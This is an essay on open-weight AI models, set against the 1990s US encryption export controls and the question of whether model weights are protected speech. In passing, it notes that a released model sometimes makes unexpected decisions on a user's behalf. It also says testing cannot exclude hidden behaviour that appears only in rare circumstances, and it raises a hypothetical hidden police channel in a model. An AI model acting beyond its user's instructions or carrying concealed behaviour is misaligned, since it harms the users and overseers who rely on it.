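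The dissident in Gladstein's example could run a 20-billion-parameter model on her laptop and keep all her prompts private. Such a model can translate a leaflet or edit a letter, but it is a poor substitute for K3 on long, multi-step tasks, including much of what she wanted her assistant to do overnight. For each task, she has to decide whether privacy or ability matters more.

### How much people use open-weight models

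Open-weight models handled 36 per cent of the tokens that passed through Vercel's AI Gateway in July 2026, up from 11 per cent in April. The gateway sends requests from business applications to models from many developers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts their share of spending at 8.6 per cent, calculated from list prices. Vercel counts only four developers as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so the total excludes models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

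The share then reached a record 62 per cent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In June, when open-weight models handled 29 per cent of tokens, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had one in production, so a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the volume. The investor Tunguz, who analysed OpenRouter's data, still describes open models as a fraction of all AI use.

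*The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 1.15 billion Hugging Face downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Downloads are a rough guide to the number of users, because automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly and one download can serve thousands of people. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 per cent of 2026 research papers relying on a single family of language models used an open-weight one, and about three-fifths of those used a Chinese one.

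These figures don't show how many people or organisations run their own copy, because private copies don't send usage data to anyone. The best indirect evidence is a survey of 1,494 developers for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, writes that companies still struggle to get open models into production. The usage figures therefore show that many people choose open-weight models, often for their price, but give little indication of how many are protected from a state.

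Usage data from OpenRouter show that users have alternatives if one developer stops. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of the platform's open-model tokens. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that no single model had more than a quarter by the end of the study period. A government that forced one developer to withdraw would affect a smaller part of this market than it would have two years earlier.

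### How a copy ages

Weights do not wear out, but the hospital also has to keep the software that runs them. When K3 was released, vLLM could run it only from a ready-made package containing several unfinished components. A hospital that saved the weights without that package might have trouble starting the model years later.

Even a working copy has no information about events after its training, although staff can supply newer documents with each prompt. Its faults also remain. Moonshot warns, for example, that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear. To deal with this, holders of the weights will have to write stricter instructions, fine-tune the model themselves, or wait for Moonshot to publish a corrected version.

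Most business users change models too often to gain much from a right to keep an old one, and continued access to new models matters far more to them. Vercel found that 81 per cent of July's tokens went to models that had not been on its gateway six months earlier. A hospital that has spent months checking a model's letters for medical errors benefits more from keeping that model, because it would have to repeat the checks after every change.

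Relying on an ageing model does the most harm when the user has an opponent. A model guarding the hospital's network in 2029 would face attackers using 2029 tools, and the leading open models already trail the closed ones by several months on cyber tasks. The hospital would have time to look for a replacement, unlike users of Fable 5 in June, but it would still depend on a developer publishing one.

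## The cryptography export controls of the 1990s and how far they resemble the case of weights

During the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Programmers published encryption software anyway, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls. Supporters of open weights often cite this history. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, the usual lesson is that such controls struggle against software that people can copy at almost no cost, and open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. This lesson is only partly right, because the controls slowed the spread of encryption for years and publication was only one of the reasons they ended.

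### What the government wanted to keep

Encryption uses a mathematical procedure and a key, which works like a password, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can easily read it. Governments and armies were its main users for most of the twentieth century, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) read as much of other countries' traffic as it could. Then cheap computers made strong encryption available to companies and private citizens. A State Department official told a court that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information from the United States, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too.

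The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, which also covers tanks, radar and body armour. Exporters needed the department's approval, and officials could take as long as they liked to decide. The law barred courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the list. Americans could use any encryption they wanted within the United States.

Congress commissioned a study of the policy from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The resulting report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), concluded that the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which the controls could do even if they eventually collapsed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that in the long run they would be able to read less and less. The second was to let the government monitor and influence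 commercial products, since any American company that wanted to sell encryption abroad had to show it to officials first.

### 40-bit keys and the Clipper chip

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to allow easy export of mass-market software with 40-bit keys. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows the algorithm can try every key until one works, a method called brute-force search.

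Within four years, outsiders had shown how weak 40-bit keys were. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, took eight days to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long that machine would need to try every key of a given length at that speed.

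| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years |

The committee could find no technical reason for the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could export stronger encryption for financial transactions, and officials usually let American companies use it in their own foreign offices.

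The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where they did not formally apply. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit keys but offered a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans took the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with a 40-bit module everywhere, and Americans who wanted stronger encryption had to replace it themselves. Most companies expected a second version to earn less than it would cost to market and support.

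Officials also looked for ways to allow strong encryption and still read the messages. One was key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key that the police can obtain. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key for wiretaps. Few people wanted such a telephone, and the project failed. In 1995 officials offered to relax export controls on products with 64-bit keys if the keys were in escrow. A year later they allowed any key length for products with a recoverable key, and let other companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products with recoverable keys.

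Key escrow would have given private encryption the same weakness as a hosted AI model, because a government could order the keyholder to hand over a user's messages without the user knowing.

### PGP, on disk and on paper

Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, wrote a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that let people encrypt email to someone they had never met. He hurried to finish it in 1991 because the Senate was considering a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. He explains in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that he gave PGP away in case the government suppressed such software later. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he recalls that he sent it to a couple of friends and that it was on the internet the next day.

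Volunteers in several countries improved PGP, and by 1994 Zimmermann was calling it the worldwide standard for encrypted email. Federal investigators treated its spread abroad as a possible export crime and investigated him for three years. They dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to Route Fifty's *A brief history of GnuPG* (2017). The investigation did not stop the copying, and Zimmermann thought the publicity had made PGP more popular.

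But the government could still frighten the people who worked on PGP. Zimmermann thanked many contributors in his 1994 preface but left out Hal Finney, who had worked on the second version, because, as he later explained, Finney lived within easy reach of American prosecutors. Publishing PGP protected the program, and to some extent its users, much better than it protected its developers.

PGP's human-readable source code was published as a printed book. The government would have found it politically hard to ban the export of a book that anyone could borrow from a library, and the State Department had already allowed the export of another book containing encryption code. Readers abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into software.

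In 1997 Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., did this on a larger scale with PGP 5.0. The export rules no longer required a licence for printed code, so the company shipped the source code to Europe in 12 volumes totalling more than 6,000 pages. There, more than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the text, according to a seller's description quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). They finished at a hacker festival in the Netherlands and uploaded the result.

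Earlier versions of PGP had been circulating abroad for years, but the scanners produced a copy that people outside the United States could use without worrying that someone had exported it illegally. Other companies got around the rules in other ways. C2Net, for example, had a team outside the United States write its encryption.

### The court cases

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption algorithms. The department said yes. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article". In its final reply to his appeals, the U.S. State Department (1995) explained that it controlled the disk because the code on it could encrypt communications, whatever information it also contained.

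Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech but held that the government was regulating its function. He thought it reasonable to treat the disk differently from the printed code, which Karn had conceded took more time and effort to use. Karn also argued that the control was pointless because the algorithms were already available abroad. Richey refused to consider this because he regarded harm to national security as a question for the president.

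As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish its source code, an academic paper about it, or instructions in English, though it later exempted the paper. A federal district judge in California ruled for him in 1996 and 1997, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher compared source code to the equations mathematicians use, because cryptographers write it to explain their ideas to each other. Nobody could publish such code online without a licence, and officials could refuse one on vague national security grounds, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. Fletcher held that this was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that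 it violated the First Amendment.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein use code to communicate, but thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to encrypt something and have no interest in the ideas it expresses. He regarded exporting the code as conduct, like exporting a machine.

Supporters of open publication still quote Fletcher's opinion, but it is not a precedent, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to the government's request for a rehearing before a larger panel of judges. The government changed the regulations before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

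Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got the most durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. He added that national security might still outweigh that protection if the government could show that the harm was real. Because of the new regulations, the court sent the case back to the district court without deciding whether national security outweighed the protection in Junger's case.

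No appeals court decision striking down the controls remained in force. Martin's ruling established that source code is speech, but left open how far the government may restrict it.

### Why the government gave way

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved responsibility for non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which put it under the Export Administration Regulations, the same rules that Lutnick would use against Anthropic. Those rules let anyone export most published software without a licence, but encryption software stayed under control even after publication. Posting it online counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it.

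The rules of January 2000 removed most of this burden. Companies could sell products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Later that year the European Union abolished controls on encryption exports between its members, and the Clinton administration then relaxed its own controls on exports to those countries and several others, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019). The European decision helps explain this later relaxation but not the January rules, which came before it.

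Business pressure was probably the main cause. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and about half of their sales were to foreign customers. Online shopping needed strong encryption for card payments. The committee had warned that foreign companies would meet the demand if American companies could not, and recommended making 56-bit encryption easy to export, as Tech Monitor reported. The committee also wanted the government to spend more on research and to punish people who used encryption to commit crimes, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

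Foreign competition was weaker than industry claimed. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996 and judged the foreign ones comparable in quality to American ones. The committee read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found that one British program accepted a key of a single character, though many American products were no safer. The foreign products were mostly separate security tools, and Commerce and the NSA could not find any general-purpose foreign software, such as a word processor, with encryption built in.

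The committee thought publication had a modest effect on use. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of people could download encryption software, but that most of them, and nearly all companies, preferred protection built into products they already used, with a vendor to call when something went wrong. James Donald, a cypherpunk (an activist for the private use of encryption), reached a similar conclusion in a comment on Financial Cryptography's post. In his experience, nobody wanted cryptographic tools, and encryption spread when programs such as Skype used it without their users noticing.

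Publication also allowed determined foreigners to get strong encryption whatever the rules said, which undermined the case for restricting everyone else, and it led to the lawsuits by Karn, Bernstein and Junger. The government announced the relaxation in September 1999, four months after Fletcher's opinion. The timing suggests that officials wanted to avoid another defeat, though business lobbying was also at its height. The Financial Cryptography post calls the change a tactical withdrawal, after which the government found other means of control and the activists drifted apart.

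*Sovereign by necessity?* goes too far in concluding that the controls failed. The committee judged in 1996 that they had significantly held back the use of encryption worldwide, though it acknowledged that a lack of interest in security was probably also a cause. Other major powers used encryption of their own design and lost little. The controls instead kept strong encryption from ordinary customers, who used whatever came with their software.

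### The bill for export-grade encryption

Websites and browsers kept the weakened encryption long after the rules that required it had gone. The 40-bit rule also limited the keys that two computers use to set up a connection, to 512 bits for the common RSA method. RSA keys are much longer than ordinary ones because attackers can break them faster than by trying every key. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled the network between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. Many servers still offered it, and a bug in Apple's Safari, Android's browser and other software made those programs accept the weak key. Researchers could break such a key in several hours on rented computers for about $100. The attacker could then read or change the traffic. The NSA's public website was among those affected.

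A related flaw, Logjam, followed in May. It was in the protocol for Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key, so even browsers without bugs were vulnerable. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Many servers shared the same 512-bit prime number, so after about a week of preparation the researchers could break individual connections in a minute or two.

The FREAK and Logjam vulnerabilities resulted from obeying the export rules. A government that forbids a developer to publish weights does not create a comparable danger, nor does a developer who leaves dangerous knowledge out of a model. A model that cannot write hacking tools is less useful to some people, but it does not let anyone into its user's computer. The export rules are more like a government requirement to build a way into a system, such as a hidden channel in a model for the police, which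 other people could eventually find too.

### What each tool does and the machines it needs

An encryption program only hides the contents of messages and files from people without the key. A criminal who uses one may deprive the police of evidence, but still needs some other way to commit the crime. A capable AI model can help with the crime itself, for example by finding a flaw in a hospital's software and writing code to exploit it. The same model can help the hospital fix the flaw, but the hospital may not do so before it is attacked.

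Supporters of open weights reasonably reply that officials also warned about terrorists and foreign armies in the 1990s, and strong encryption went on to secure the world's online shops and banks. The privacy argument for encryption also carries over well, since a model running on a user's own machine protects its owner's privacy in a closely similar way. But while experience with published encryption shows that people can live with messages the police cannot read, it gives little idea of the effects of publishing a model with the hacking skill of Mythos 5. This is the most important difference between the two cases for the critics' claim.

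Supporters should also worry that a model doesn't protect a small user against a much larger opponent the way encryption does. No government could buy enough computers to try every key in the table's last row, so the dissident in Gladstein's example could use PGP to hide her messages even from the NSA, as long as the NSA did not get into her computer or find a flaw in the software. But a government with more computers than she has can run a better model.

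The committee drew a useful distinction between hardware and software. It said a government can control encryption hardware much as it controls other munitions, but a floppy disk with encryption on it looks like any other disk, and anyone can copy it perfectly. Weights are as easy to copy as PGP, but running the largest models takes hardware that governments can track. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer in 1991, so its history is a good guide to what happens when a developer publishes a model small enough for a laptop, but not a good one for Kimi K3, which most people can use only through a hosting company.

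### Whether outsiders can rebuild it or read it

Controls on encryption software had a basic weakness because the ideas behind the software were already public, and a government that suppressed one program would soon face another. Zimmermann took PGP's algorithms from the academic literature. Bernstein's source code took up fewer than four printed pages, and his English instructions explained the same method to programmers step by step. The committee pointed out that people could carry such knowledge across borders in their heads.

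According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), nobody can rebuild a leading AI model from a published paper, partly because most developers of open-weight models keep their data or training methods private. A government therefore has more control over weights before their release than the United States ever had over encryption, because it can order the developer not to release them and no outsider has an equivalent.

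Other developers can train similar models, and an American ban on publishing weights would leave foreign users with good Chinese substitutes. Foreign competition is a stronger argument against export controls today than it was in 1996, when the US government could not find one foreign general-purpose program with encryption. A ban might still work if every country with a capable developer agreed to it. The United States sought such an agreement for encryption in the 1990s, and in 1998 it got the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to cover strong encryption. It relaxed its own controls just over a year later.

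An expert can also learn more from reading encryption code than from reading model weights. PGP Inc. printed its code partly so that others could check it for mistakes or hidden weaknesses. About 80 volunteers proofread the scanned text, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a message to a cryptography mailing list (Antonomasia, 1997). K3's weights, printed as text at 3,000 characters a page, would fill about a billion pages, and nobody could tell from reading them what the model would do.

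Supporters can answer that very few PGP users read its code and that the rest relied on those who did. Researchers who have a model's weights can likewise test it far more thoroughly than they could through an API, and everyone else can rely on their findings. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) notes that some supporters argue this scrutiny helps people find and fix flaws quickly. Testing does find many faults, but it cannot show that a model has no hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, whereas a reader of PGP's code could check that it did what Zimmermann said it did. This difference matters a great deal to someone who fears the government of the country where the model was made, but much less to someone who mainly fears losing access.

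### Whether it counts as expression

The 1990s cases help publishers of source code more than publishers of weights. Fletcher relied on cryptographers' statements that they used source code to explain ideas to each other, and expressly left open the question of object code, the version that a computer runs. Weights look more like object code, because no person wrote them and people copy them to run the model. Richey focused on what the disk did, and Nelson's dissent took a similar approach. That reasoning would fit weights even better than it fitted encryption.

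A developer's best answer is Martin's view that courts should consider a thing's function when they judge the government's reasons for restricting it, but should not use that function to deny protection altogether. Researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can study and build on them, which is a normal way of sharing scientific work. The argument is weakest in Martin's comparison with a musical score, because musicians can read a score but not even specialists can read weights. Whether the First Amendment protects weights is a separate, unresolved dispute.

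The answer could decide whether the US government may require a licence before an American developer publishes model weights. It has no effect on Chinese law, and a hospital in France could not use it to judge whether its copy of a model will keep working.

### What society gives up

Publishing PGP was as irreversible as publishing weights. A government that delays a release by mistake can still allow it later, as the United States did with encryption in 2000. But the delay in the 1990s left Americans using browsers with weak encryption for years, and some software still supported that encryption in 2015.

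Encryption kept the contents of messages from the police, but they could sometimes get the same information by searching a suspect's computer, questioning witnesses, or obtaining a copy from the recipient. If someone uses downloaded weights to plan an attack, investigators may catch the person only afterwards, because no developer sees the requests. The comparison with encryption is fair where the marginal risk is very low, as it may be for most current open models. It becomes misleading if a model gives an untrained person the skill of an expert.

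Judges in the 1990s did not press the government to show how much harm its export controls prevented. Richey declined to examine the question, and Martin required officials to prove real harm only after they had relaxed the rules. Supporters of publication have reason to distrust government claims of harm, including Lutnick's in June, though the danger may be real even if officials haven't proved it.

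The committee's finding that major powers kept using their own encryption applies only partly to weights, though it is often taken as proof that export controls burden the innocent and miss their targets. The NSA's main targets in the 1990s were foreign governments, which could hire mathematicians. Critics of open weights fear foreign governments too, but also criminals and lone attackers who could never train a model themselves. A control on publication that failed against China could still keep a powerful model from these criminals and lone attackers, unless a Chinese developer published one just as good.

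## Whether the law protects the publication of weights

An American developer can post a model's weights online without the government's permission because one section of the export regulations allows it. The Commerce Department can amend that section. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech may also protect publication, and the department could not override that protection, but no court has decided whether it covers weights.

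### The published exclusion

The EAR apply only to items that are "subject to" them, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes published material. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include public libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit, so weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face should qualify. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic depended on the models being subject to the EAR, so as the regulations stand, BIS could not send the same letter about a model whose weights are already public.

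Some open-weight licences make this less certain. Moonshot requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to K3, and Meta's licence prohibits certain uses of Llama. These terms mostly restrict using the weights rather than sharing them, so they probably do not matter. BIS would have a better argument against a developer that let people download a model but forbade them to share it.

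A bigger gap concerns timing. Weights are unpublished until the developer posts them, and the section doesn't settle whether BIS could stop a planned release by sending a letter the day before. The exclusion does cover some steps toward publication, such as sending a dataset or an algorithm to a journal's editors, which suggests that its drafters wanted authors to decide what to publish.

BIS has made two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the regulations unless its source code is also public and meets certain conditions, a rule left over from the 1990s controls. Since 2020, files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine can use directly to make a gun, or its frame or receiver, also stay under the regulations after someone posts them online. The gun exception is the closer parallel to weights, because it singles out files by what a machine can do with them.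 BIS could try to write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models. It would bind developers under American jurisdiction but not Chinese ones, whose export law excludes technology in the public domain.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order suggests that the exclusion for published technology gave even Anthropic a plausible argument against the order. If answering a prompt releases a model's technology, as the government's theory required, then selling subscriptions to the general public looks a lot like publishing it. The argument would have been stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. But it would also mean that Anthropic had published a model's technology without any outsider ever seeing the weights, and a court might well find that as odd as the government's theory.

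### The AI Diffusion Rule and control number 4E091

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first export control written for weights, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, and it also created control number 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Training compute is a crude measure of what a model can do, but a company can calculate it without testing the model.

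BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives an amateur protocols and troubleshooting advice for making a weapon. Both open-weight and closed-weight models can pose these dangers, but 4E091 did not apply to any model whose weights were published. BIS explained that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being.

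According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), 4E091 also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described the result as a scale that could "float upwards" with each stronger open release. A company could also train a published model further and keep the result closed without a licence, up to a limit that the two firms report differently. WilmerHale gives it as 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever is higher, and ArentFox Schiff as 2.5 × 10^25 or 25 per cent.

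Suppose an American laboratory had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no published model had been trained with nearly as many. The laboratory would have needed a licence to send the weights to a company in Brazil. It would not have needed one to post them on Hugging Face, where both the Brazilian company and Russian military intelligence could have downloaded them. If a competitor had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the laboratory could have sent its weights to Brazil without a licence, even without publishing them.

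Under 4E091, a developer could exempt a dangerous model from the licence requirement by publishing its weights, even though publication left the model unchanged and made it available to everyone BIS was worried about. By contrast, most consumer products leave the United States without a licence because they pose little danger wherever they end up, and an exporter cannot make a dangerous product exempt by giving it to more people.

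BIS had a sound argument for part of this. It reasoned that nobody planning an attack would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free, so controlling the weaker model would achieve little. But the argument does not cover the release of an open model stronger than anything already available, the case in which publication adds the most risk. The gap had no effect at first because, as WilmerHale reports, BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold. It would probably have mattered little to companies that sell access to closed models, since few would give away their main product to avoid an application, but it mattered for developers who meant to publish anyway.

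Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* attributes the exemption partly to the backlash against SB 1047, a California safety bill covering open models that the governor vetoed in 2024.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. BIS said the rule had "stifled American innovation". No control number for weights replaced 4E091, which is one reason Lutnick had to rely on a letter to a single company a year later.

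### The August 2026 exemption from testing

In early August 2026 the White House finished the voluntary system for reviewing new models that the June executive order called for. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models made by American companies are exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

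Officials have not publicly explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models after the alarm over Chinese ones. The timing fits, since Nvidia had published the industry letter defending open weights only in July, but this explanation remains a guess.

If the review is meant to catch dangerous models, the exemption is backwards, because a test before release is worth more for an open model than for a hosted one. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 after officials complained, but a developer of open weights could not do that to copies people had already downloaded. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. It also benefits users who distrust Washington, because officials have less opportunity to ask for changes to a model they never review. But it gives developers no legal right,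 and the administration can withdraw it without telling the public.

### Whether weights are speech

The 1990s rulings on encryption treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the most forceful argument against extending this reasoning to weights. Nobody writes weights, even a skilled engineer cannot tell what billions of them mean without running the model or analysing it with a computer, and people mostly use them to make a machine do something.

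A developer could reply that weights do communicate, because researchers who have them learn how the model works. Rozenshtein answers with an example that the legal scholar Orin Kerr used to criticise the ruling in Junger's case. The best way to explain a new padlock is to let someone take it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. Robbing a bank is not speech either, even though it would be a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. If an object counted as speech whenever it conveyed information about itself, the First Amendment would apply to everything.

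Rozenshtein then took the argument further with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The Supreme Court treats conduct as communication when someone intends a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it, and they argue that publishing weights normally fails both conditions. They also do not think a model's answers make its weights protected speech. ChatGPT can tell a user that Paul was the best Beatle even if neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI agrees. Salib's law review article, *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), compares the developer to a parent, since a child's remarks are not the parent's own expression.

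Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, defends the opposite view, though only for language models and not for models of, say, protein folding. Paradis distinguishes the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from the weights, which are data representing an enormous body of human writing that developers choose carefully. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do the work. Paradis sees no reason to treat a language model differently, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis also rejects the objection that people can't read weights, because they can't read the marks on a CD either.

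The CD is a weak comparison because a CD player reproduces the one song the musician recorded, while a model can produce any number of texts that its developer never saw or approved. Paradis concedes that models are much further removed from their sources than recordings are, but finds nothing in existing doctrine that makes this decisive. *NetChoice* is also uncertain support. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* reads the same opinions as showing that almost every justice doubted, at least in that setting, whether the use of AI tools is protected speech.

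Paradis is more persuasive on the danger of letting officials judge a model's views. Chinese regulators already vet models for political content, and an American official with the power to refuse licences could be tempted to do the same. But courts can guard against this without treating all weights as speech. Rozenshtein, Salib and Bloomfield agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

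A court could also find that weights are partly expressive and still uphold a ban on publishing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that the source code of a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing the code because the order was aimed at what the program did. Since people can read source code but not weights, developers who persuade a court that weights are speech may still get no more protection than the DVD program did.

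Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a First Amendment right to use a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. But he argued in April 2024 that most users reach models through the cloud and so do not need the weights. That argument is weaker now, because two years later the government shut off a hosted model in an evening, and anyone who wants protection from such a shutdown needs access to the weights.

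### What a licensing law would have to satisfy

How a court classifies weights determines how hard it will look at a law restricting them.

| How a court treats weights | Level of review | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| As speech, like a book | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| As partly expressive, or as a tool for speech | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and no greater burden on speech than that interest requires |
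| As a functional object, like a padlock | Rational-basis review | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |

Rozenshtein, Salib and Bloomfield expected SB 1047 to pass intermediate scrutiny. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model could not reasonably be expected to help cause mass casualties, or to take precautions against such use. Those precautions were probably impossible for a model with public weights. They thought the requirement was still constitutional, just as a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year is, even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. The law would have failed scrutiny if officials had rejected certifications without reading them, or had set the standard impossibly high on purpose. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the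 government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

If weights are speech, requiring developers to get a licence before they publish is also a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Fletcher raised this objection to the encryption licences. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed a permit system only with strict safeguards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI models, applies this doctrine to weights. Officials would need clear standards and would have to decide promptly, a court would have to be able to review a refusal quickly, and the government would bear the burden of justifying the refusal.

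Lutnick's June order would fail on nearly every point because it came with no public standards, deadline or hearing. The 2018 Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights. It suggests a licensing system modelled on government approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. Those reviews can take years, a delay no court would accept for a film or a book. A government that required similar reviews for weights would risk having them struck down if courts treated weights as speech.

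Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is good advice even for someone who finds Rozenshtein convincing. Clear standards and a right to go to court protect a developer from an official with a grudge, whether or not weights are speech, and a law with those safeguards is less likely to be struck down in its first lawsuit.

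A deadline for officials to decide is riskier for models than for films. If officials miss the deadline on a film, the cinema can show it, and the state can still prosecute if the film breaks the law. If they miss it on a model, the developer can publish the weights, which no court can then recall. The inability to recall weights is the government's best argument for requiring permission in advance, and a licensing law would have to address it, perhaps by letting a judge extend the deadline when officials present evidence of a specific danger.

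Judges have occasionally allowed the government to block publication of dangerous technical information. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A refusal to license American weights could fail in the same way if a Chinese developer released an equally capable model.

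Just Security's essay proposes a narrower system than a general licence. Developers would assess each model's risk. Models with dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, would be available only to vetted researchers, and developers could publish the rest freely. This system would be easier to defend as narrowly tailored than a threshold based on training compute, which covers large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones.

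### How close the courts have come

The closest rulings, in Junger's case and *Corley*, concern source code, and no court has extended them to weights. A later appeal over design files for 3D-printed guns left the restriction in place, although a dissenting judge relied on *Corley*.

Cases about AI companies have so far addressed other questions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law but said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, Lawfare reported in June. The case is on appeal. It concerns what a state can force a developer to say, so even a victory for xAI would not establish a right to publish weights.

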